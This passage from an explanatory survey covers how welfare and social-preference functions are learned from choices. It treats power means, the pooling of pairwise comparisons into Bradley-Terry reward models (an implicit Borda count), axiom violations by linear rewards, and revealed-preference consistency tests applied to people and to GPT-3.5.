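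No member of the family can represent a person who strictly prefers (4, 4) to (4, 10). Each member either scores (4, 10) higher or, if p is −∞ or the second person has no weight, scores the two outcomes equally. Pardeshi and colleagues allow for noise by making the chance of each choice depend on the difference between the logarithms of the scores. The chance of choosing (4, 4) is then never above one half, so a model that fits this person's other choices has to treat this one as noise. If she makes this choice every time, the best fit comes from an extremely negative p, a zero weight on the second person, or so much noise that both options are always equally likely. The fitted model would then describe an envious person as concerned only with the worst-off, indifferent to the other person, or careless.

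Andreoni and Miller fitted a similar equation, a weighted power mean of the two payoffs, to the choices of dictators with real money at stake. Capraro and colleagues report that 57 percent of the dictators did not follow a simple rule, and that Andreoni and Miller sorted these into three groups. The estimates of the exponent p were 0.62, −0.35 and 0.67, with weights on the dictator's own payoff of 0.76, 0.65 and 0.58. All three groups satisfy strict efficiency, but any estimate from this equation would have given that result. A power mean with equal weights and p below 1 perfectly fits the choice of the dictator who split her ten dollars evenly, and it ranks (6, 10) above (5, 5).

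Researchers choose power means partly because of these guarantees. The axioms in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) require a ranking of outcomes that works for any set of utilities, treats people anonymously and satisfies weak efficiency. The ranking of two outcomes must depend only on people's utilities in those two outcomes, and it must not change when the utilities are rescaled in a way that carries no information. With some further technical conditions, every ranking that meets these requirements is given by a power mean with equal weights.

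Pardeshi and colleagues hope to use the learned function both to imitate good decision-makers and to understand their ideas of fairness. They argue that using the wrong model to imitate someone carries less ethical risk if the learned function must be a power mean. This is a fair point about imitation, since the function will not copy a decision-maker's waste. But the restriction is a drawback for understanding the decision-maker, because if an official regularly makes people worse off for no benefit, the learned function will not show it.

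### Learning the function from decisions

Pardeshi and colleagues analyse two learning tasks. In the first, the learner sees everyone's utilities under each decision and the welfare score the decision-maker assigns to it. In the second, the learner sees pairs of decisions and which of each pair the decision-maker prefers. The second task is more realistic, since officials rarely put a number on social welfare but do leave a record of their choices.

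The researchers prove that if the learner already knows the weights, the number of examples needed does not depend on the number of people, d, when the data are scores, and grows with log d when they are comparisons. If the learner must also estimate the weights, the number grows with d log d in both tasks. If a share r of the comparisons are wrong at random, the required number is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2r)², which is about 1.6 for 10 percent errors and 25 for 40 percent.

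These theorems guarantee that the learned function will be nearly as accurate as the best power mean, but they don't limit how badly the best power mean fits the decision-maker. Collecting more decisions from an envious official would only bring the learner closer to the best power mean, which leaves out envy.

Similarly, the experiments cannot show whether real decision-makers use a power mean, because Pardeshi and colleagues used one to compute all the welfare scores. They started with the utilities of 18 people involved in a US food-donation service, including donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations. An earlier project had estimated how much each person valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of organizations, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a value of p and random weights, computed the welfare scores, added noise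 and tested whether their algorithm could recover those values. The estimates improved with more examples and less noise.

The estimates of p were less stable in the comparison task, where the true value was −1.62, than in the scoring task, where it was 2.72. The researchers suggest this may be because changing p affects the fit less when p is negative. If so, the learner will have the most trouble distinguishing degrees of concern for the worst-off, which many users would want to know.

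### Flexible models and thin data

A neural network can score outcomes from their payoffs without requiring the score to rise when someone's payoff rises. With enough suitable data, it can reproduce the envy, spite and indifference in people's choices that a power-mean formula rules out. It can also violate axioms in cases where the people's own choices did not.

Suppose all the training choices come from dictator games with ten dollars to divide, where no outcome is better for both players than another. The network will still assign scores to the payoffs (5, 5) and (6, 10), but its architecture, starting values and training procedure will determine which scores higher. More choices of the same kind would not help, so the researcher needs games in which the total varies, or a restriction on the network that forces the score to rise with each payoff.

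Having too little data causes problems even for small equations. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2026), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, simulated 73 choosers who each made 60 choices between two outcomes, then tried to recover the parameters behind those choices. The correlation between true and estimated parameters was 0.97 for a one-parameter equation, 0.63 for one with seven parameters and 0.44 for one with nine. Inaccurate parameters can still give accurate predictions, because different parameters can imply nearly the same choices in the sampled games. But they may imply different choices in other games, which an axiom test may include.

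Flexible models can also contain assumptions about how scores become choices. Many models score each option separately and then convert the scores into probabilities with a standard formula. These models always satisfy Regularity, which means that adding an option to a menu never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there. In an experiment by Filiz-Ozbay, Ozbay and Vu, 104 dictators assigned probabilities to different ways of dividing ten dollars. Hashidate and Yoshihara (2026), in *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving*, report that 42 percent of these dictators violated Regularity. A network that scores options one at a time cannot reproduce these violations, no matter how large it is. Some models of deliberate randomizing make violations inevitable, so they cannot reproduce the choices of the 58 percent who committed none.

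Hashidate and Yoshihara propose a model in which Regularity can fail only when the new option raises the menu's moral standard. In their worked example, a dictator first chooses between keeping ten dollars and splitting them evenly. Adding the option of giving everything away raises the probability of the even split from 28.5 to 32.2 percent. A model that scores each option separately can only predict that this probability falls or stays the same.

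### Different motives, same choices

Stanley and colleagues also estimated the preferences of real people. They had 73 undergraduates repeatedly choose between two outcomes and predict each other's choices. Each outcome paid both players between 1 and 5 points, drawn at random, so the games covered many combinations that ordinary dictator games leave out. The researchers fitted 526 equations and ranked them by a measure that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. The older equations did poorly, with Andreoni and Miller's ranked 255th, Charness and Rabin's 268th and Fehr and Schmidt's 292nd.

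The winning equation has separate weights for the chooser's own payoff, the other player's payoff, envy and guilt. It also has three exponents, which let the effect of a payoff or a gap grow faster or more slowly than its size. The last column below shows how well the simulation recovered each parameter.

| Parameter | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on own payoff | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
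| Weight on other's payoff (altruism) | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Exponent for own payoff | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Exponent for other's payoff | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Exponent for gaps | 1.38 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

A third of the students had a negative altruism weight, which Stanley and colleagues interpret as spite. In 68 percent of the students, the guilt weight was greater than the envy weight, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assume. Neither finding is secure, because we can't separate the four weights without the exponents. If we raise the own-payoff and guilt weights by 0.5 each and lower the altruism and envy weights by 0.5 each, every outcome keeps the same score.

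For example, suppose an envious altruist has weights of 0.2 on her own payoff, 0.5 on the other player's, 0.75 for envy and 0.25 for guilt. She gives the outcome (2, 4) a score of 0.9. A more self-interested person with weights of 0.7, 0, 0.25 and 0.75 also gives it 0.9. The two give every other outcome the same score as well, so no set of choices could distinguish them.

To check their result on guilt, Stanley and colleagues compared an envious agent with a guilt-heavy one, using an equation without exponents. The guilt-heavy agent fitted better when the own-payoff weight was high and altruism was low, as in most students' estimates. But the two agents had the same envy and guilt weights as the two people in the example, so the envious agent would fit just as well with a lower own-payoff weight and more altruism. Their result on guilt depends on the exponents, two of which the simulation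 recovered poorly, and on a small penalty they used to stabilize the estimates.

Pareto efficiency depends on combinations of weights that can be identified from the choices. When the chooser is behind, an extra point for the other player changes her score by the altruism weight minus the envy weight. When she is ahead, it changes her score by the altruism weight plus the guilt weight. At the average estimates, and ignoring the exponents, these effects are about 0.03 and 0.30. In the Charness-Rabin equation, they correspond to a σ of about 0.04 and a ρ of about 0.42, which are within the social-welfare range. Charness and Rabin's own estimates are similar. People who were ahead put a large weight on the other player's payoff, while people who were behind put almost none on it unless the other player had mistreated them.

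The average student therefore satisfies strict efficiency, but only narrowly when behind. Given how much the estimates vary, many individual students probably violate it. Some of the apparent spite may also be strategic, since the players could meet again.

In games where both players act, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses the score x + a · y for the prisoner's dilemma, where x is the player's own payoff and y is the other player's, and rules out spite by requiring a to be at least 0. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A player with a = 0.5 should cooperate if she expects cooperation, for a score of 6 rather than 5. If she expects defection, she should defect, for a score of 3 rather than 2.5. Two equally altruistic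 players with different expectations could therefore choose differently, and a researcher who ignored beliefs could mistake one for generous and the other for selfish.

The wording of the options can also affect choices, but an equation that uses only payoffs can't represent that effect. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which people chose between an equal division and one with a higher total. More people chose the equal division when it was labelled "more fair", and more chose the higher total when it was labelled "more generous". If such an equation were fitted to choices made under either set of labels, the effect of the labels would appear as a preference over payoffs.

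## What happens when many people's choices are pooled into one model?

Researchers often have too few choices from each person to fit a separate model, so they pool everyone's choices and fit one model. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) describes a project in which online workers compared pairs of patients with kidney disease and chose who should receive a kidney. The researchers pooled the answers and fitted a single score for each type of patient. A kidney exchange algorithm then used the resulting ranking to help determine which patients to favour.

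If the people in the pool disagree, the fitting procedure has to resolve their disagreement. In effect it is a voting rule, although nobody chose it as one.

### Fitting one score to many people

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score r. The chance that a person chooses *a* over *b* is

P(a over b) = e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and if *a* leads by 1 or 2 points, it is 73 or 88 percent. Let n_ab be the number of times that someone in the data chose *a* over *b*. The likelihood of the data is the product of P(a over b)^(n_ab) over all ordered pairs, and the researcher picks the scores that make it as large as possible. This is the same as minimizing the sum of

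n_ab · ln(1 + e^(r_b − r_a))

Each choice adds a penalty that is close to zero when the chosen option scores much higher and keeps growing as the chosen option falls further behind.

When the formula is fitted to one person's choices, a natural interpretation is that she has a true score for each option and sometimes makes mistakes. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that pooling many people's choices weakens this justification for the formula. If 60 percent of people always choose A over B and 40 percent always choose B, the fit is the same as for one person who chooses A 60 percent of the time, so the model treats a disagreement about values as random error.

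### The hidden voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how often each option beats the others. They assume that every option can receive any score, that the pairs are drawn uniformly at random, and that there is unlimited data.

This holds because, at the best fit, the model's total predicted wins for each option must equal its actual wins; otherwise, a small change in the option's score would improve the fit. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality between predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on ranking tournament players.

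Suppose people judge three ways to pay two strangers. Allocation A pays them $14 and $2, B pays $8 and $6, and C pays $5 and $5. Sixty percent of the judges care about the total and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 percent care about the worse-off stranger and rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Judges who choose the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
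| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The Borda count is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. B therefore comes first, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. With A's fitted score set to 0, B's is 0.31 and C's is −1.24. The model predicts that 58 percent of people would choose B over A, but only 40 percent do.

This result depends on allocation C, although C is nobody's first choice and pays both strangers less than B. Without C, the model would fit the 60–40 split exactly and rank A first. How often C appears in the data also matters. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for options drawn at unequal rates, in which the Borda count becomes a weighted average. In this example, B comes first if C makes up more than a fifth of the options drawn, and A comes first if it makes up less. Adding near-copies of C, such as 5.05 and 5, has much the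 same effect as drawing C more often. The experimenter's choice of which allocations to show people therefore influences the fitted ranking, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove that influence.

The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer C to B, the Borda count of B would fall to 0.8 and A would win. Their answers would look like a preference for waste, since C is worse for both strangers. This matters only when people know their choices will train a policy and can guess how.

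Researchers disagree about whether B is the wrong winner. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a similar example with colours and consider the result a poor reflection of the group's preferences. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over those with narrower majority support. Every judge here ranks B first or second, while 40 percent rank A last.

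### What unrestricted scores guarantee

Real data rarely include the same number of comparisons for every pair of options. Noothigattu and colleagues allow any number of comparisons per pair, but still let every option have its own score. They prove that the fitted scores then satisfy a version of Pareto efficiency. If *a* beats *b* more often than it loses to *b*, and has more wins and fewer losses than *b* against every other option, then the fitted score of *a* is at least as high as that of *b*. Otherwise, swapping the two scores would improve the fit.

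This condition tolerates mistakes, which is useful because a few people choose an option even when it is worse for everybody. The fit also responds sensibly to new data, since adding a choice of *a* over *b* never lowers *a* relative to any other option and never raises *b*.

The fit can still violate pairwise majority consistency. In an example from the paper, *a* beats *b* by 3 choices to 2, *a* beats *c* by 3 to 2, and *b* beats *c* by 10 to 1. The majorities give the ranking *a, b, c*, but the fitted scores are 0 for *a*, 0.316 for *b* and −1.256 for *c*. The lopsided win over *c* raises *b*'s score above *a*'s. The same failure can occur when every pair is compared equally often, as with the three allocations above.

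Noothigattu and colleagues tested how common the failure is by sampling datasets with three options in which the majority preferences between pairs agree on a ranking. The fitted Bradley-Terry model ranked the options differently in 16.6 percent of these datasets. The researchers drew the size of each majority uniformly between a bare majority and unanimity, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the failure occurs in real datasets.

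Merging data can also reverse a conclusion that each dataset supports on its own. Suppose that in one study *a* beats *c* by 6 to 4 and *c* beats *b* by 100 to 1. In another, *a* beats *c* by 6 to 4 and *b* beats *a* by 100 to 1. A model fitted to either study alone ranks *a* above *c*. The pooled fit ranks *c* first and *a* last, because the two lopsided results outweigh the narrow ones. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this sensible, and it is hard to disagree given the numbers. But it means that a model of two groups combined can rank one allocation above another when both groups favour the reverse.

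### When the score depends on features

A separate score for each option is no help with an option that is not in the data. A policy has to evaluate new options, so researchers usually compute the score from an option's features. In the simplest case it is linear, with a fixed weight for each feature:

r = θ₁ · (first feature) + θ₂ · (second feature) + …

This restriction removes the Pareto guarantee. Ge and colleagues study fitting methods that add up penalties ℓ(r_b − r_a), one for each person who prefers *a* to *b*. They prove that, for every such method whose ℓ meets two conditions, there is a set of options and voters for which the fit violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. First, ℓ must take some value below ℓ(0), so that scoring all options equally isn't automatically the best fit. Second, ℓ must be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.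 (A function is convex if its slope never falls as its input rises.) The Bradley-Terry penalty ln(1 + e^x) meets both conditions.

The proof's example of such a case has three options with two features each: *a* at (2, 1), *b* at (1, 1) and *c* at (0, 0). It uses the Bradley-Terry penalty, and two-thirds of the voters rank the options *a, b, c* while the other third rank them *c, b, a*.

1. **The fit ignores the second feature.** The majority is equally large in every comparison, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The first weight equals the score of *a* minus the score of *b*, which is 0.47. The second equals twice the score of *b* minus the score of *a*, which is 0.
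2. **Each option gets a near-copy.** For a small number ε, place *a′* at (2 − ε, 1), *b′* at (1 − ε, 1) and *c′* at (−ε, 2ε). Suppose that the majority gives both features a weight of 1, and that the minority gives the first feature a weight of −1 and ignores the second. These weights produce the rankings above. They also make *c′* better than *c* by ε for both groups, so everybody prefers *c′*.
3. **The copies barely change the fit.** If ε were zero, each original comparison would simply appear four times, and comparing an option with its own copy would add a constant penalty. The best weights would stay at 0.47 and 0. For a small enough ε, they stay close to those values.
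4. **The fit reverses the unanimous preference.** With weights near 0.47 and 0, *c′* scores about −0.47ε and *c* scores 0.

At ε = 0.01, the best weights are about 0.46 and 0.02, and *c′* scores −0.004. The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because weights of 1 and 1 would give the majority's full ranking, but the fit returns a different one. The published proof contains a slip, which *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) describes as correctable. The proof places *c′* at a height below ε, where the majority's weights would favour *c*. A height of 2ε avoids the problem for the Bradley-Terry penalty.

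The example depends on *c* and *c′* being nearly identical. At ε = 0.1, the unanimous comparison changes the weights enough that the fit ranks *c′* above *c*. The theorem shows that a violation is possible, but it doesn't show that violations are common or large.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why the failure requires disagreement among voters. With one consistent voter whose preferences are linear in the features, the fit can keep increasing the weights until it gets every comparison right. When voters disagree, large weights increase the loss, because each disputed comparison penalizes a large gap between the two options' scores, whichever option scores higher. This limits the size of the weights, which then depend mostly on comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features. A small difference in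 features may get almost no weight, even if voters agree on it unanimously.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure persists when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The range of comparisons in the data matters more. For linear scores, Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto efficiency in an idealized case where the comparisons are equally long and point in all directions equally often, but majority consistency can still fail. Other repairs change the fitting method.

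### How much people care

Even a model that matched every majority preference could choose badly, because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B by 0.1 units of utility and 40 percent prefer B by 0.9. B is then better by 0.3 units on average. If the 60 percent had the strong preference and the 40 percent the weak one, A would be better, but everyone would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons.

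They illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The fitted model therefore gives information about the grant a low score, although poorer students need it much more than the others mind seeing it. The model's scores do match average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. The assumption of identical distributions fails when people disagree deeply about one option but not another.

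Researchers measure how much welfare a learned policy can lose by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the learned policy. A distortion of 3 means that the learned policy may achieve only a third of the average utility that was possible. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for people whose individual choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a parameter β that measures how reliably a person chooses what she prefers. For large β, the distortion of the standard method is at least about β and at most on the order of β². If each person contributes a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2.

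More reliable choosers make the problem worse. When choices are noisy, a person with a weak preference picks the other option fairly often, so the choice frequencies contain some information about how strong the preference is. They contain little of this information when choices are reliable, because people with weak and strong preferences then behave almost identically.

These bounds hold when the policy can choose any option. Developers of language models usually require the tuned model to stay close to the original. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) find that under this requirement, the distortion of the standard method can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on how the pairs were sampled.

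With only one comparison per person, researchers cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two options from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. This is a particular problem for anyone who cares about equality. Suppose one option gives everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the Nash product favours the first option. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people, under some assumptions about the form of their preferences.

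Economic experiments usually far exceed this minimum. The Berkeley students who divided tokens made 50 choices each, and the researchers knew which student made each choice. Pooling such data into one score discards the record of who chose what, which developers of language models often don't have. Researchers can instead fit a model to each person and then combine the models by an explicit rule. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a food-donation project that did this with the Borda count. The result can have the same drawbacks as a pooled fit, but the designers can see the voting rule and replace it.

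### From language models to allocation games

Siththaranjan, Ge, Hollender and their coauthors proved their theorems about reward models used to train language models, where the options are answers to a prompt. Noothigattu and colleagues had public decisions such as kidney allocation in mind. The mathematics applies to any options, including divisions of money, but only if the data and the model meet the theorems' conditions.

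The Borda result requires a small, fixed menu in which each allocation has its own score and people compare every pair equally often. It doesn't cover experiments that draw new payoffs for every choice. Ge's theorem requires a score that is linear in its weights and a convex penalty. Many standard economic models qualify. For example, the equations of Fehr and Schmidt and of Charness and Rabin (the latter without its term for misbehaviour) are linear in their weights when payoffs and the gaps between them are treated as features, and researchers often use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert their scores into choice probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover models with several types of people or separate weights for each person.

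The people in the pool must also disagree about the same options, and whether they do depends on how the researcher codes the payoffs. Suppose the possible payoffs to player 1 and player 2 are (5, 5), (6, 4) and (9, 2). Two-thirds of the choosers always want more for player 1, and one-third always want more for player 2. If the choosers are selfish players and the researcher codes each payoff as "own" or "other's", they all have the same preference, and the fitted model gives the chooser's own payoff a positive weight. If she codes the payoffs as "player 1's" and "player 2's", the choosers disagree about every pair of options.

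Under the second coding, the best-fitting model scores (5, 5) above (10, 10), although every chooser would prefer (10, 10). Two-thirds of the choosers prefer (6, 4) to (5, 5), (9, 2) to (6, 4) and (9, 2) to (5, 5), so in the best fit the score rises by equal steps from (5, 5) to (6, 4) to (9, 2). In the first step player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1, and in the second player 1 gains 3 and player 2 loses 2. The steps are equal only if player 2's payoff has twice the weight of player 1's, and the score then rises only if both weights are negative. The best fit is −0.47 for player 1's payoff and −0.94 for player 2's.

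No pair in these data has a unanimous winner, so the fit doesn't violate the axiom as Ge and colleagues state it. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the axiom to comparisons outside the data, and the fit violates that version, which is more relevant to a learned policy because the policy will be applied to new allocations. Adding a fourth option of 5.01 each changes little, and the fit still ranks it below 5 each even though everyone prefers it. Adding 5.10 each instead makes both weights positive, at about 0.37 and 0.19. The risk is therefore greatest when the data contain almost no choices in which everyone can gain, as in ordinary dictator games. Requiring positive weights would also prevent the violation.

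Unanimity in these theorems means agreement among the people whose choices are pooled, which is different from efficiency in money. If all the judges preferred (4, 4) to (4, 10), a model that respected their unanimous view would have to favour (4, 4), even though it gives one person 6 less and the other no more.

There is little evidence from real data, and none of it comes from economic games. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted linear scores to the *Machine Deliberation* dataset, which records each person's judgements separately, and counted how often the scores contradicted a unanimous or majority preference. Their method had 16.12 percent fewer violations than the standard linear Bradley-Terry fit, so the standard fit does produce some on real judgements. But the figure combines violations of unanimous and majority preferences, and contradicting a narrow majority is much less serious than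 contradicting everybody.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a different effect of pooling, using a dataset in which people judged some pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the fitted models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model fitted only to the harmlessness judgements rated the harmful answer higher for 3.7 percent of the prompts, compared with 52.4 percent for the model fitted only to the helpfulness judgements and 25.1 percent for the model fitted to both. The judgements in this dataset conflicted because people were given different instructions, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when groups with different values are pooled.

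No one seems to have made a comparable count for pooled choices between allocations. The closest evidence is the representative-person model of Bruhin and colleagues, in which the envious minority does not show up. Experiments that record who made each choice already contain the data for a direct test. A researcher could fit one model to everyone, find the pairs of allocations on which nearly all participants agree, and count how often the model ranks them the other way.

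## How can a model's choices be tested for consistency?

Researchers can test whether a single preference could explain all of a model's choices. This test needs only the choices themselves, whereas comparing the model's rankings with people's preferences requires data on those people. Economists developed the method, called revealed preference analysis, to study shoppers, and Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied it to generosity in *Giving According to GARP*. In their experiment, the player who divides the money, called the dictator, in effect buys two goods, money for herself and money for the other player, at prices the experimenter sets.

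Suppose she has 12 tokens and the prices are (1, 2), so each dollar for herself costs one token and each dollar for the other player costs two. She chooses (2, 5), meaning $2 for herself and $5 for the other player, which costs 2 + 10 = 12 tokens. The prices then change to (2, 1), and she chooses (5, 2), which also costs 12 tokens.

In the first round, she chose (2, 5), although (5, 2) would have cost only 9 tokens and left her 3 to spare. In the second round, she chose (5, 2), although (2, 5) would have cost only 9. If she always has some use for spare tokens, no preference can explain both choices.

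### From a contradiction to a score

Let q_t be the pair of payoffs she chose in round t, and p_t the prices in that round. Then p_t · q_s is what round s's choice would have cost in round t. If that is no more than she spent in round t, she could have afforded q_s and took q_t instead, so she directly revealed a preference for q_t over q_s. Such preferences can form chains, because preferring q₁ to q₂ and q₂ to q₃ implies preferring q₁ to q₃. GARP requires that whenever a chain leads from q_t to q_s,

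p_s · q_t ≥ p_s · q_s

In words, if she prefers q_t, it must not have been cheaper than q_s when she chose q_s. Fisman and colleagues describe the check as a search for loops:

1. Calculate what every choice would have cost at every round's prices.
2. Draw an arrow from round t to round s if round s's choice would have cost no more than she spent in round t.
3. Look for paths of arrows that return to where they started. GARP fails if any arrow in such a loop points to a choice that would have cost strictly less.

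One small inconsistency is enough to fail the check, so researchers usually also report the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). They repeat the check but draw an arrow only if round s's choice would have cost no more than a fraction e of what she spent in round t. The CCEI is the highest e at which the violations disappear, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In the example, each choice would have cost 9 tokens in the round where she spent 12 on the other, so the CCEI is 9/12 = 0.75.

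A CCEI of 1 doesn't quite guarantee that GARP holds. Suppose she chooses (4, 4) in the first round and (5, 2) in the second. In the first round, (5, 2) would have been cheaper than (4, 4). In the second, (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, her whole budget. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still 1 because with any e below 1, (4, 4) no longer fits the second-round budget and the violation disappears.

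### What a pass implies

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budgets satisfy GARP if and only if some locally nonsatiated utility function explains them. A utility function is locally nonsatiated if every outcome has a better one arbitrarily close to it. Afriat also showed that if any such function explains the choices, so does one that is continuous, concave and increasing in both payoffs.

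Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give a proof that constructs this function. If GARP holds, there are numbers u_t and positive numbers λ_t that satisfy, for every pair of rounds,

u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t · (q_s − q_t)

The utility of any outcome q is then the smallest value of u_t + λ_t p_t · (q − q_t) across the rounds. Since the prices and the λ_t are all positive, each expression rises when either player gets more, so the utility rises too.

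Some learned policies automatically satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If a policy always picks the outcome within its budget that a fitted preference model scores highest, that model is a utility function that explains the choices. The Fehr-Schmidt equation is locally nonsatiated, because raising both payoffs by the same amount always raises its score, so a policy that maximizes it satisfies GARP whatever the estimates of envy and guilt. The test is more informative about policies that choose in other ways, such as a network that maps prices directly to payoffs, a policy that samples from predicted probabilities, or a language model that answers in words.

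### How consistent people are

Andreoni and Miller gave 176 economics students 8 or 11 budgets each. Eighteen students violated GARP, but for 14 of them, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would remove every violation. Three students scored below 0.95, a common but arbitrary threshold. The 76 Berkeley students who divided tokens on 50 budgets look much less consistent. Only 8 satisfied GARP, but 54 scored above 0.90, including 41 above 0.95.

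Most of this gap could come from the length of the tests. A person can violate GARP only if the budget lines cross and her choices fall on the wrong sides of the crossing. The two budgets in the example cross at (4, 4), so, leaving aside choices exactly at that point, she violates GARP only if she gives herself less than 4 in the first round and more than 4 in the second. Someone who picks a random point on each line makes each of these choices a third of the time, so she fails the test only one time in nine.

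The economist Stephen Bronars proposed using such random choosers to measure a test's power, which is its ability to detect inconsistency. The studies of giving report these results:

| Test | Budgets | Random choosers who satisfy GARP | People who satisfy GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller, first four sessions | 8 | 22% | 91% |
| Andreoni and Miller, fifth session | 11 | 5% | 85% |
| Fisman and colleagues | 50 | 0% | 11% |

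The number of choices in a test also affects the CCEI, because extra choices can lower it but never raise it. Random choosers average 0.91 on 8 budgets drawn as in the Berkeley experiment and 0.60 on 50. A score of 0.91 after 8 choices is therefore little evidence of consistency, but after 50 choices only 12 of 25,000 simulated random choosers scored above 0.90.

Inconsistency also appears in choices other than giving. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), a paper on forecasting demand, uses test data from an experiment by Ahn and colleagues in which 154 people chose investment portfolios from 50 budgets with three goods. Twenty of the participants satisfied GARP, and the mean CCEI was 0.870.

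Andreoni and Miller also simulated choosers by drawing each choice at random from the choices real students had made on that budget. With 8 budgets, 76.4 percent of the simulated choosers violated the axioms, and with 11 budgets, 85.7 percent did. A learned policy would behave the same way if it perfectly predicted the distribution of the students' choices on each budget and sampled from it independently each time. It would usually be inconsistent, even though nearly all the students were consistent.

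Random choosers are fairly easy to detect, but a chooser who departs only slightly from a stable preference can pass a short test, as Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) emphasize in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*. They prove that if choices change smoothly with prices, a large enough number of randomly drawn budgets will, with high probability, reveal any departure above a given size. In their simulations with four goods, detecting small departures required large samples. The theorem is hard to apply because the required number of budgets depends on how sharply the chooser responds to prices, which the researcher may not know. Low power is still less of a problem for a trained policy than for a person, because a researcher can easily test a policy on thousands of budgets.

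### What the index measures

Economists often describe the CCEI as the share of income a person doesn't waste. In the example, one of the two outcomes must be at least as good for her as the other. If (5, 2) is at least as good as (2, 5), she overspent by 3 tokens in the first round. Otherwise, she overspent by 3 in the second. Polisson and Quah defend this reading beyond the example. If her CCEI is 0.9, then for any increasing utility function she might have, she could have done as well in at least one round with a budget about 10 percent smaller. For some such function, she could not have saved much more than that in any round.

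Echenique (2021) questions the wasted-income interpretation and shows that a person can get a higher CCEI than someone with more stable preferences. In the example, she wasted income only if her preference stayed the same throughout. If she wanted to be generous in the first round and had changed her mind by the second, she got what she wanted both times and wasted nothing. We can't tell from her choices whether she pursued a fixed preference badly or her preference changed. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency* (Dziewulski, 2020) offers a third interpretation, in which the index measures how different two options must be before the person can tell them apart.

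The CCEI is also sensitive to isolated mistakes. If the person in the example makes 48 more choices that create no new violations, her CCEI stays at 0.75, the same as if she had contradicted herself throughout. Her Houtman-Maks index, the largest share of choices that are consistent with each other, would be 49/50, but this index counts a trivial violation as much as a serious one. A report that gives both indices, the number of budgets and the scores of random choosers is much more informative than one that gives only the CCEI.

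### Tests of language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied such a test to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods on each of 25 budgets. There were 100 runs in each of four domains. In one domain, the model played a human decision-maker dividing money between itself and a randomly matched person. In that domain, 81 of the 100 runs satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.997, compared with 0.967 for a sample of Americans given the same task. The test had high power, since 99.9 percent of random choosers violated GARP.

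The result depended heavily on how the choices were presented. The instructions normally gave prices as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues gave them as points per unit, the average CCEI for dividing money fell to 0.698, and the model tended to buy more of whichever good was more expensive. When they replaced the budget line with 11 options, the average fell to 0.871. People's scores also fell in some domains under these changes, but by less. The high score therefore reflects how GPT-3.5 handled a familiar format and is poor evidence of a stable preference about sharing money.

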